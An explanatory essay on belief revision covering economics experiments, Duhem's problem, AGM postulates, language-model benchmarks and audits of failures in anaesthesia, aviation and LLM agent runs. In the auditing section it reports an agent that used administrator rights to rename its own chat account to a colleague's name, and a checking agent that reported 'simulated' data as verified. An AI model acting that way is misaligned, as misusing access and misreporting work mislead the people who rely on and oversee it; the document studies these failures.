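In an open auction, the price rises until one bidder drops out. Ellis and Spiegler represent this by making the rival's bid an observed variable, which puts the rival's signal only one link away. If the rival drops out at 30, their signal was 15 and the object is worth 25. With two bidders, this is a simplification, because the auction ends when the rival drops out. The other bidder still has to imagine the rival dropping out, but only at the current price. In the experiments Ellis and Spiegler cite, people bid more sensibly in open auctions than in sealed ones.

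### What the experiments support

Voting experiments distinguish the ability to draw an inference from the ability to see that it is needed. Niederle and Vespa describe one in which a computer draws a ball from a jar of seven red and three blue balls. A committee of three guesses the colour by majority vote, and the participant wins a prize if the committee is right. The other two members are computers. One always votes red, and the other always votes for the ball's true colour. These two disagree only when the ball is blue, so the participant's vote matters only then, and the participant should vote blue. About 15% of participants vote blue.

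In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) let participants in a similar experiment see the computers' votes first. About three quarters of those who could see that their vote would decide the result voted correctly. When they went back to voting without this information, only 20% did, even after that practice. Esponda and Vespa's later experiment kept the votes hidden but told participants that their own vote would count only if the computers disagreed, and 54% voted correctly. The other 46% must have had some further difficulty. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa attribute a large part of several well-known mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, to the same cause.

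People have similar trouble when deciding what to offer for a company. The company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any offer at least that high. An offer of 120 gains 60 if the company is valuable and loses 90 if it isn't, so it loses 15 on average, while an offer of 20 gains 5 on average. Only about a fifth of participants made the best offer given their attitude to risk. That share more than doubled when there were two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120 to its owner, and the buyer made a single offer that went to both.

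In *Contingent Belief Updating* (2024), Aina, Amelio and Brütt asked participants to estimate which of two bags a coloured ball had come from, either after seeing its colour or while only supposing that it had that colour. When participants only supposed the colour, their estimates were on average more than 50% further from the correct answer than when they saw it, and they drew weaker conclusions from the evidence. Most of the academic economists whom the researchers asked beforehand expected considering the possible colours in advance to make no difference or to help.

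These experiments give good evidence that people reason better from what they have observed than from what they only suppose. They are less direct evidence about the driver, who has some reason to believe that the road is closed and isn't just supposing it. Ellis and Spiegler's model treats suppositions and beliefs alike, as unobserved variables. But someone who ignores what winning would imply might still reason well from a belief that the road is closed.

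Ellis and Spiegler also built their model after most of these results were known, and chose the flows to fit them. They allow two links in the auction but only one in the company problem, where two would make the problem too easy. This looks like adjusting the model to each experiment, although a limit of one link would produce the mistakes in both.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake. In experiments by Rehder that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants learned about a chain of three variables. Once they knew the value of the middle variable, the first should no longer have affected their judgement of the last, but it did. They may have imagined connections that the experimenter hadn't mentioned. A model that only removes paths from the true network can't easily explain this.

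### Predictions that nobody has tested

Ellis and Spiegler suggest new experiments based on Kakuro, a number puzzle in which the entries in each row and column add up to a given total. Suppose a row contains cells A and B, which add up to 12, and a column contains A and C, which add up to 9. Someone told that A is 5 can get B and C in one step each. Someone told that B is 7 has to work out that A is 5 before getting C. Either hint is enough to solve the puzzle, but the model predicts that people will find the second less useful. Most adults could probably solve this small puzzle either way, so a good experiment would need larger puzzles, or clues that leave some uncertainty.

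Another prediction applies when an agent observes the variable at one end of a chain and considers the others in order of distance. If its belief about a far variable is correct whatever the probabilities are, its beliefs about all the nearer ones are correct too. A driver who reliably revises their belief about the map by the right amount should therefore do the same for their belief about the road. One correct answer about the map doesn't show that the driver's belief about the road is correct, since the answer could be luck.

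The order in which someone considers the variables affects which of their beliefs end up wrong. Suppose the chain continues beyond the map to whether its publisher is still in business. A driver might work out the right probability for the publisher directly from the missing cars, and only then consider the map, treating the road and the publisher as independent evidence about it. The driver would then be wrong about the map, even though it is closer to the observation than the publisher is. Finding such a driver wouldn't refute the model unless the experimenter also knew the order in which the driver had considered the variables.

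### Why reasoning further can make things worse

Suppose again that it is four in the morning, when cars are equally rare on open and closed roads, and the driver forgets the time. A driver who stops after one step wrongly doubts that the road is open but correctly keeps their confidence in the map at 0.90. One who reasons a step further lowers that confidence to 0.62, so the mistake spreads to their belief about the map and they over-revise.

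Ellis and Spiegler reach the same conclusion with a network of four variables in which every earlier variable affects every later one. They compare an agent who ignores one variable completely with an agent who accounts for only some of its connections. For some probabilities, the first agent makes better decisions. Longer inference is therefore sure to help only if it doesn't leave out something else that matters.

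### Links the agent never had

The model assumes that the agent knows every variable and every true link but fails to use some of that knowledge. This leaves out a driver who has never considered that maps go out of date. The experiments also leave out such people, because the experimenters explain the rules and the possible events. Aina and colleagues say that they set aside cases in which people are unaware of a possibility. Other economists study those cases separately.

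In Piermont's (2021) model, from *Hypothetical Expected Utility*, being able to think hypothetically is instead equivalent to being able to recognise what implies what. The model doesn't have to distinguish a bidder who knows how bids depend on signals but doesn't use that knowledge from one who has never understood how they do.

An agent can also get the direction of a causal link wrong. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by Spiegler in which a disease causes a harmless symptom, but a dieter thinks the symptom causes the disease. The dieter takes a supplement that hides the symptom and does nothing else. On days without the supplement, the symptom and the disease tend to appear together, so the dieter concludes that removing the symptom prevents the disease. Every step of this reasoning may be correct given the dieter's beliefs about the causes. Comparing how often the disease occurs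 with and without the supplement would show that the supplement doesn't work, but the example assumes that the dieter never questions those beliefs.

Missing links matter for diagnosis because a driver who has never connected the map's age with the road at first behaves like one who knows the connection but stops too early. Both put the road at 0.44 and keep trusting the map. Their behavior should differ once they reach a barrier. The driver who knows the connection can now take the remaining step directly from an observation, and should lower their trust in the map to 0.33, unless the relevant belief is in another compartment of memory and doesn't come to mind. The driver who lacks the connection will believe the barrier but look for another road on the same map, and only an explanation of how maps go out of date would help them.

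## Choosing which premise to give up

When the suction catheter stuck, Doyle's program could trace the failed prediction to two assumptions, that the catheter was thin enough and that the tube was open, but could not determine which was false. Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics. A prediction depends on a group of hypotheses. If it fails, at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Quine later extended the point to all beliefs about the world.

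Logic alone can't solve Duhem's problem of which premise to give up, because giving up either one removes the contradiction. But people usually have reasons to trust some premises more than others. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, treat using such reasons to choose as a different problem, which scientists solve daily.

### Dividing the blame

In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling used probability theory to work out how much a failed prediction in astronomy should count against each of the assumptions behind it. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to predict a slow change in the moon's motion, and the observations disagreed. The prediction also assumed that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. An extra assumption like this, which connects a theory to what people observe, is called an auxiliary hypothesis.

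In an example with invented numbers, an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that tides are weak a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. The observed result is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

| Newton's theory | Tidal friction | Probability before | Multiplied by the probability of the result | Probability after |
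|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Weak | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Strong | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| False | Weak | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| False | Strong | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while the probability that tides are weak falls from 0.6 to 0.13. It is therefore rational for this astronomer to keep the theory and give up the assumption that tides are weak. This choice was also correct, since tidal friction does slow the Earth's rotation.

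The answer depends heavily on how doubtful the auxiliary was beforehand. If the astronomer had also given weak tides a probability of 0.9, both probabilities would have fallen to 0.47. Someone who starts at 0.9 and decides only after seeing the bad result that the starting figure should have been 0.6 is counting that result twice.

### Excuses that can absorb any result

The same reasoning can protect a false belief. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that even a perfectly rational person could resist contradicting evidence if they held the belief strongly enough and tended to favour auxiliary hypotheses that fit whatever happened. Gershman thinks people do have this tendency. For example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, not that it worked by chance.

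A failed prediction can even strengthen a belief. Suppose the moon result still had a probability of 0.5 if Newton's theory was true and tidal friction was strong, but only 0.1 if the theory was false. The probability of Newton's theory would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, because the theory combined with strong tidal friction would explain the result better than any rival theory did.

The effect of further failures depends on whether each one needs a new excuse. If the theory fails four tests like the original one, each relying on its own auxiliary with a probability of 0.6, the theory's probability falls to 0.78, then 0.59, 0.37 and 0.19. But if all four tests rely on the same auxiliary, it falls to 0.78 after the first failure and stays there, because the later failures are equally probable under every remaining possibility.

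Conspiracy theories can explain away contrary evidence with a single excuse, that anyone who presents it may be working for the conspirators. More specific excuses tend to need further ones. In Gershman's example, Holocaust deniers have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they claim the missing people emigrated, immigration statistics contradict them. If they call the statistics false, they have to explain why someone falsified them.

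Research on stereotypes fits this pattern. Gershman describes a 1983 study by Weber and Crocker in which people changed a stereotype more when contradicting traits were spread across many members of a group than when a few members had most of them. A few people are easier to dismiss as exceptions.

An experiment by Dorfman, Gershman and others also provides some direct evidence that people take auxiliary hypotheses into account. Participants looked for gold in two mines, each with a fixed chance of producing gold or rocks. They knew that in one condition a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold, and in the other a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Finding rocks is better evidence of a poor mine when only the tycoon interferes, and participants learned more from rocks in that condition. But they also showed an overall bias towards good news.

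Gershman concludes only that resisting evidence doesn't prove someone irrational, and says that nobody has yet tested his account systematically. Mandelbaum argues that people don't update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, and that belief change instead works like a "psychological immune system". Researchers could compare the two accounts by studying people with the same starting probabilities but different personal stakes in the belief. They should respond alike if Gershman's account is right, but those with more at stake should resist more if people are protecting themselves.

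### Telling a good excuse from a bad one

Some explanations that protect a theory from contradicting evidence turn out to be true. Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that an unknown planet could be responsible, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Many astronomers reported seeing the planet he proposed, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

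When Le Verrier proposed them, both planets were reasonable guesses and definite enough for astronomers to look for. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described auxiliary hypotheses as a protective belt around a theory's core, and thought that changing them was progress if it led to new predictions, some of which came true. Neptune met this standard. Karl Popper, another philosopher, thought that a proposal about the ether did not. Physicists had believed that light travels through this substance, and an experiment by Michelson and Morley seemed to contradict this. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce the result. Popper objected that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

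Dorling's calculation doesn't require any new predictions, and Hartmann (2024) doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos. But it shows why testing the blamed auxiliary matters. After the failed prediction, Newton's theory has a probability of 0.78. If a separate measurement shows that tidal friction is strong, that probability returns to 0.9. If friction turns out to be weak, the theory must be false, because the moon result has ruled out the combination of Newton's theory and weak friction. The 0.78 is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An astronomer who blames the tides and then declines an easy chance to measure the friction is acting as though the measurement had already shown it to be strong.

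James Chadwick carried out a test of this kind in the 1920s. Hans Pettersson's assistants had reported flashes on a screen, which were evidence that certain materials emitted particles. Ernest Rutherford's assistants had seen no flashes in similar experiments. Rutherford's side could have called Pettersson's assistants unreliable without testing them. Chadwick had them watch the screen under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted, and they reported flashes at the same rate.

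The pupils who blamed the meters when the readings contradicted their theory of the light bulb could have run a similar check by swapping the two meters. If faulty meters were hiding a real difference in current, the readings would probably have differed after the swap. Blaming the meters was reasonable at first, but less so for a pupil who didn't want to swap them.

### How the same evidence can move two people apart

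People who disagree about an auxiliary hypothesis can also disagree about which way the evidence points. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) gives the example of two managers, Alice and Bob, who are considering Carol for promotion. Her résumé mentions that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. Alice thinks the directory is reputable, but Bob doesn't.

Suppose Alice and Bob read Carol's résumé, which mentions a directory. Alice starts with probability 0.6 that Carol is qualified and 0.9 that the directory is reputable, while Bob starts with 0.4 and 0.1. They agree on everything else about how the evidence arises. If the directory is reputable, a qualified person's résumé will mention it with probability 0.9 and an unqualified person's with probability 0.1. If it is disreputable, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, because only an unqualified person is likely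 to pad a résumé with it. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly after reading the résumé, and Alice's probability that Carol is qualified rises to 0.90 while Bob's falls to 0.21.

Finding out whether the directory is reputable would bring Alice's and Bob's views closer together again. If they learned that it was, Alice would move to 0.93 and Bob to 0.86. Arguing about Carol would be much less useful.

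Jern and colleagues prove that two people can't move in opposite directions about a yes-or-no hypothesis if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer, whatever else they believe. For them to do so, some further variable has to be involved, such as the directory's reputation. Psychologists have often assumed that it is rational for people to move closer together after seeing the same evidence, but irrational for them to move apart. Jern and colleagues find no basis for this in the simple networks they study, each of which allows either both movements or neither.

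People's beliefs can move further apart even when they agree about how reliable the evidence is. Alice expects a Republican to win an election, giving Rogers 0.6, Rudolph 0.2, and the Democrats Davis and Daly 0.1 each. Bob gives Daly 0.6, Davis 0.2 and each Republican 0.1. They both think that a poll will name the eventual winner with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. One poll names Rogers and another names Daly. Alice's probability of a Republican win rises from 0.80 to 0.85, while Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Together, the polls support Rogers and Daly equally and count against the other two candidates, so Alice and Bob each give their original favourite a higher probability than before.

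Jern and colleagues based this example on a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups became more confident in their original view. The calculation shows only that this could have been rational. The participants may instead have looked for faults only in the study they disliked. Asking them beforehand what would make such a study trustworthy would help distinguish the two explanations.

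### What the logic of belief revision requires

Another approach, AGM, treats each belief as either held or not held, without assigning probabilities. It is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The agent's beliefs form a set that includes everything that follows from them. AGM distinguishes contraction, which removes a belief without adopting its opposite, from revision, which adds a new belief and keeps the set consistent. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), an agent revises its beliefs by first removing whatever conflicts with the new belief and then adding it.

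The theory consists of postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. These are the main ones:

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information together imply |
| Vacuity | If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up |
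| Consistency | The resulting beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent information has the same effect, however someone words it |

Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that these are standards for rational revision, so people who break them are not counterexamples. Even as a standard, Success is demanding. An anaesthetist who followed it could never dismiss an oxygen reading of 80% as a measurement error. The best way around this is to define the new information carefully. The anaesthetist should accept that the monitor shows 80%, which leaves open whether the patient's oxygen is really that low.

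The postulates still don't solve Duhem's problem. When the catheter sticks, the agent has to give up the belief that it is thin enough, the belief that the tube is open, or the rule that a thin enough catheter will pass through an open tube. The postulates allow any of these choices. They even allow the agent to discard every old belief that doesn't follow from the new information.

AGM leaves the choice to a ranking called entrenchment, which represents how reluctant the agent is to give up each belief. If the belief that the tube is open is more entrenched than the belief that the catheter was thin enough, the agent concludes that the catheter was too thick. This resembles Dorling's comparison of 0.9 with 0.6, but a ranking can't show that the belief the agent keeps has become less certain. The postulates also don't determine whether the ranking is sensible, so a team that ranks "the tube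 is open" above everything else will satisfy them while making the same mistake every time.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, add that the same set of beliefs is compatible with many rankings, so two agents with identical beliefs may revise them differently when something surprises them. The theory also specifies the agent's new beliefs after each revision but not its new ranking, so it offers little guidance about the next surprise. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for a series of revisions. One implies that if a later report contradicts an earlier one, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have held after hearing only the later report. Readers who kept attributing the warehouse fire to the paint did not meet this standard.

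### How language models compare with the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests language models against these postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl. It uses 2,400 artificial reasoning problems of varying logical complexity, in which new information may contradict the information the model already has. All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion, and they also failed at Preservation, the benchmark's term for keeping unrelated beliefs stable.

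Over several revisions, the models both kept information that a later message had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance fell faster over a series. These two models date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

These results are consistent with the difficulty that models had in predicting what a gene fault would do, since accepting a new statement and avoiding an obvious contradiction takes much less reasoning than working out which other beliefs the statement affects. But the models may just have lost track of earlier statements as the problems grew longer. And because the original AGM postulates allow an agent to discard even unrelated beliefs when it meets a contradiction, a model that fails on Preservation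 may be breaking a sensible rule that AGM doesn't contain.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) tests small models on logic problems from two existing collections. It makes a small change to the premises and checks whether the model changes its answer when it should. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B was right 67% of the time before the change and 47% after it. When the correct answer changed, the model failed to switch in 60% of cases. Phi-4-mini-instruct did better, at 95% before and 85% after. These tests are too small to give precise rates, but they show that a model can solve a problem and still fail to revise its answer when the premises change.

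### When the hidden premise concerns the evidence itself

Sometimes the false premise is that the evidence was what it seemed. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that standard Bayesian updating can't always withdraw a belief in such cases. Huber (*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, 2014) explains the argument with the example of Sophia, who looks at a sock and becomes confident that it is red. She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red, so her confidence should return to its original level.

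Because Sophia isn't certain of the colour after looking, she needs a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied one:

P<sub>new</sub>(A) = Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>old</sub>(A | B<sub>i</sub>) × P<sub>new</sub>(B<sub>i</sub>)

The B<sub>i</sub> are the possibilities that the experience bears on directly, here "red" and "not red". Looking changes their probabilities, and the rule then updates the probability of any other belief A. It leaves the probabilities of A given red and of A given not red unchanged.

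This causes the trouble. Before looking, Sophia gives trick lighting a probability of 0.01, whether or not the sock is red. After looking, the rule keeps it at 0.01 in both cases. The lighting therefore remains irrelevant to the colour, and learning about it has no effect. Things go differently if Sophia updates on the proposition that the sock *looks* red. Suppose that red socks always look red, while other socks do so only in trick lighting:

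| What Sophia updates on | Probability of red before looking | After looking | After learning about the lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sock is red", raised to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "The sock looks red" | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

In the second row, looking at the sock also raises the probability of trick lighting from 0.01 to 0.09, because it is another possible explanation for what she saw.

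Huber argues that the first row is correct for the agent it describes. If looking affects only Sophia's belief about the colour, she does not know whether that belief came from sight, from something she heard, or from nowhere, so she has no reason to think that the lighting matters. The example seems paradoxical only because readers know that she looked. In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) likewise argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities.

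Miller (2016) argues in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* that updating on how things look isn't a complete solution, because it assumes that beliefs about how things look can't be undermined. Miller points out that Jeffrey's rule applies only after an experience has already changed some probabilities, and that this earlier change need not keep the colour and the lighting independent. Looking at the sock could directly lead Sophia to give a probability of 0.91 to a red sock in normal light, 0.01 to a red sock in trick lighting, and 0.08 to a sock of another colour in trick lighting. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, her probability that the sock is red falls to about 0.1, as it should.

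In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on a theory. Under this rule, Sophia would learn that the sock is red if the lighting is normal, and nothing about its colour otherwise. Huber replies that the rule is only a special case of Jeffrey's rule, applied to more finely divided possibilities.

These replies seem to make the mathematics work, but they all require Sophia to connect the colour with the lighting when she looks, or at least to know that her belief came from looking. If trick lighting had never occurred to her, she could still correct her belief by remembering that the sock had looked red under that lamp and reassessing how strongly this showed that it was red. She couldn't do this if she remembered only her conclusion that the sock was red.

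A language-model agent can lose the same information when it shortens its notes. Suppose it tests an old copy of a program and records only that the program works. If it later reads that the copy was out of date, its notes won't show that the conclusion came from testing that copy.

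## Auditing past decisions for evidence that was available and unused

When a belief turns out to be false, an auditor can search the record for earlier observations that counted against it. Checking how the person, team or machine handled each one helps show which step failed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that suits such an audit. A language-model agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then waited 81 turns for Alex to reply, until the run ended.

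### The procedure

The audit has four steps:

1. State the false premise in a sentence, and note when the agent began to rely on it. Here the premise is "Alex has received my question", and the agent relied on it from the moment it sent the message.
2. List the observations that were available before the failure and were more probable if the premise was false than if it was true. Judge this from what the agent knew at the time.
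3. Give each observation one of the four codes below.
4. Record what the agent believed and did next, including any belief it gave up.

Wang and colleagues use these codes. The last column matches them to the steps between seeing evidence and acting on it.

| Code | What the record shows | What may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Used | The agent questioned the premise because of the observation | Nothing yet, though related beliefs and the plan may still need to change |
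| Acknowledged without effect | The agent mentioned the observation and kept the premise | Linking or revising |
| Never mentioned | The observation reached the agent, which did not mention it | Registering, linking or revising |
| Never seen | The observation existed but did not reach the agent | The search for evidence, or communication within a team |

In the Alex Turner case, two observations revealed the mistake, and the agent responded to neither. Alex's silence was also evidence. Suppose a colleague who has received a message has a 5% chance of replying in any one turn. One silent turn is then very weak evidence, but 81 in a row have a probability of only 0.016 if Alex got the message. They are certain if Alex didn't, so the silence is about 64 times as probable in that case. (Alex might also have been away, which would make the silence weaker evidence.) An auditor who coded each turn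 separately would find 81 observations too weak to matter, so it makes more sense to code the whole silence as one observation.

The code "used" needs a strict definition, because an agent can respond to an observation without questioning the premise. For example, an agent that notices it is going in circles may try a different action but keep the belief that caused the circling. The code "acknowledged" covers two failures that are useful to separate. In the first, the agent links the evidence to its hypothesis but fails to revise it. In the second, the agent only repeats a reading and may never have made the link. Ríos-García and colleagues show an example of the first, in which an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and still gave the same molecule as its final answer.

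What an auditor finds also depends on when they think the wrong premise was adopted. Wang and colleagues compared the step where they thought each error began with the step human labellers had marked as the decisive mistake. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs. In another 37, Wang and colleagues chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step only acted on it. In those runs, an auditor who starts from the labelled step will miss any evidence that arrived between the two.

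### The records an audit needs

People's memories of an emergency are poor evidence for an audit. Schwid and O'Donnell (1992), in *APSF Sponsored Simulator Research Aims at Reducing Errors*, note that anaesthetists keep poor records during a crisis, miss information and misjudge how much time has passed. The researchers instead used a computer simulator that recorded the patient's vital signs and every decision, and encouraged participants to think aloud.

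A log of actions shows what someone did, and speech gives some idea of why, but neither is enough alone. In the *Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the cockpit recording from an airline crash at Little Rock, Reitan (1999) warns readers not to draw conclusions from the transcript without other evidence.

For a language-model agent, the auditor needs the full trace, with each tool result exactly as the agent received it. The record should also cover the software that runs the agent. One of the collections that Wang and colleagues used contains 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection's labels, 21 of these 25 failures are attributed to an agent other than the coordinator. Those agents may have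 made mistakes earlier, but an auditor who didn't know about the filter would misunderstand how the runs ended.

### Guarding against hindsight

The auditor knows that the premise was false, which makes any ambiguous observation look like a warning. One safeguard is to show the record, one observation at a time, to someone who doesn't know the outcome, and ask how probable each observation would be if the premise were true and if it were false. Another is to mix in cases where the premise was true. If readers find just as many "warnings" in those cases, the warnings were weak evidence that the premise was false. The audit should also list observations that supported the premise, since the agent had to weigh those too.

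### Anaesthetists in a simulator

Schwid and O'Donnell tested thirty anaesthetists: ten residents, ten faculty members and ten in private practice. Each worked through six simulated cases without knowing what would go wrong. The first two had no planned emergency and let participants get used to the program. The other four involved a breathing tube in the gullet, a heart short of blood, a severe allergic reaction and a stopped heart. According to *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), 63% of participants made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan despite inconsistent cues. That figure doesn't show how often they ignored a given cue.

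The monitor detected no exhaled carbon dioxide because the breathing tube was in the gullet, but two residents missed the diagnosis. One accepted the reading but wrongly blamed severe bronchospasm, and the other thought the monitor had failed. An auditor would code both responses "acknowledged without effect", even though the residents needed different help.

Participants missed the allergic reaction 60% of the time. Many assumed that the patient's fast heartbeat meant too little anaesthetic, and gave more without checking the blood pressure. This was another kind of failure, since they never saw evidence that they could have had at once by asking. An auditor should separate this from cases where nobody could have obtained the evidence.

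Participants who rechecked the blood pressure only every three minutes made more treatment errors than those who checked more often. Those who gathered more information during the allergic reaction were more likely to diagnose it. The extra checking may have improved their performance, or better anaesthetists may check more. Schwid and O'Donnell accept that people may behave differently in a real operating room, but they doubt that the simulator caused mistakes such as misinterpreting the absence of carbon dioxide.

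Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, also studied anaesthesia residents in simulated crises. She describes both fixation and an opposite error, diagnostic vagabonding, in which a doctor jumps from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any thoroughly. An audit that counted only unused evidence might score this doctor highly, because every new sign changes the diagnosis. The fourth step of the procedure therefore includes beliefs that the agent gave up. For each abandoned diagnosis, the auditor should ask what evidence counted against it and how strongly.

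Rudolph attributes failures in these crises to limits in reflection and communication rather than weak technical knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation for Schwid and O'Donnell's participants, 30% of whom didn't know the usual dose range for a drug they had to give by continuous infusion. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may see every cue without understanding what it means.

### Flight 1420

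In *Pressing the Approach*, a 2007 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes describe a NASA study of 19 airline accidents. In at least nine, they found plan continuation bias, a tendency to carry on with the original plan when changed circumstances require a new one. One of their main examples is American Airlines Flight 1420, which ran off the end of a runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, on 1 June 1999. The captain and ten passengers died.

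The crew knew from the start that thunderstorms might affect the landing. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-82*, an account of the crash by the US aviation regulator, the controller told them on first contact that a storm was moving through the area, with gusts of 44 knots. They could see lightning, but the first officer thought the storm was about 15 miles from the airport and that they had some time. Berman and Dismukes point out that the crew could not yet know whether they would land before the storm arrived, which is a reason not to count these early warnings as ignored evidence.

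About eleven minutes before landing, the controller warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The crew asked for a different runway so they could land into the wind. The new route pointed their weather radar away from the storm for several minutes. Heavy rain had already begun at the airport, but the crew didn't learn of it until about three minutes before landing.

By then they had strong evidence against the premise that the wind would allow a landing. The airline's limit on a wet runway was a crosswind of 20 knots, and the captain knew this. The runway pointed to about 040°, and the crosswind is the wind's speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. This gives the following results for four wind reports from the last few minutes of the flight:

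| Before landing | Wind reported | Crosswind | What the crew did | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | From 350° at 30 knots, gusting to 45 | 23 knots, gusts of 34 | The first officer read it back as 030° at 45 knots | Never seen correctly |
| 2½ minutes | From 350° at 32 knots, gusting to 45, with a second windshear alert | 25 knots, gusts of 34 | Nobody acknowledged it; the captain asked for 20 knots more speed | Never mentioned |
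| 2 minutes | From 340° at 31 knots | 27 knots | The first officer acknowledged it | Acknowledged without effect |
| 1 minute | From 330° at 28 knots | 26 knots | The captain said, "this is a can of worms" | Acknowledged without effect |

The first officer's mistake in the first row matters because a wind from 030° at 45 knots would have produced a crosswind of only 8 knots, so the wind the crew repeated supported their plan. An auditor who read only the controller's words would conclude that the crew had ignored a clear warning. In the second row, the extra speed suggests that the captain heard the alert, although nobody answered it. The captain's remark in the last row shows that he knew the approach was going badly, but not that he had compared the wind with the limit.

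The crew also passed up a chance to get better evidence. The first officer had taken out the flight manual to check the crosswind limit, and the captain signalled to put it away. The captain was right about the 20-knot limit, but the manual set lower limits for poor visibility, and the limit that applied in the last two minutes was 10 knots.

The codes don't show why the crew carried on. Berman and Dismukes think that people who expect one situation notice fewer signs of another, especially when those signs arrive a few at a time. The pilots had also been awake for more than 16 hours and had too much to do. They could have stayed silent because they were exhausted or because they didn't connect the reports to their plan.

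An auditor should code each member of a team separately, because a single code for the whole team can hide the fact that one member had evidence another needed. In 2000, Flight 1455 touched down more than 40 knots too fast and overran a runway at Burbank, California. The captain later said that he had no idea of the speed. The first officer could see that the approach was outside the limits, but said nothing because the captain was doing all he could to correct it.

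Berman and Dismukes argue that almost any experienced pilots would be vulnerable to similar errors if they knew only what these crews knew at each moment. Judging crews by what they knew at the time is the right way to avoid hindsight, but a study of accidents can't show that crews usually make these errors, because it leaves out the pilots who turned back. It also leaves out those who carried on and landed safely, which they say is what usually happens.

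The crew of Flight 1420 forgot to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that help a plane brake after landing. The FAA describes computer calculations in which the plane, with its spoilers out and steady reverse thrust, could have stopped about 700 feet before the end of the runway. If it had, the crew would still have neglected the same wind reports, but probably nobody would have audited the flight.

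### Failed runs of language-model agents

Wang and colleagues applied their codes to 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure did. Agents acted on it in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In the remaining run, it may be that no agent saw the evidence. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

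Agents noticed and responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

These numbers don't measure how often agents use contradicting evidence, because every run in the sample failed. Suppose such evidence appears in 100 runs, and agents use it in 60 and ignore it in 40. Using it usually prevents failure, so only 4 of the 60 fail, compared with 36 of the 40. An auditor who reads only the 40 failures will find that agents used the evidence in 4 of them, or 10%. This is about the rate Wang and colleagues found, yet the agents in this invented example use the evidence 60% of the time. Applying the same codes to successful runs would show how much the rate among failures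 differs from the rate among all runs.

Longer runs also have more opportunity to produce contradicting evidence. It appeared in 90% of the Magentic-One runs and 64% of those from a second system, CaptainAgent. The Magentic-One runs had a median of 33 steps, compared with only 9 for CaptainAgent.

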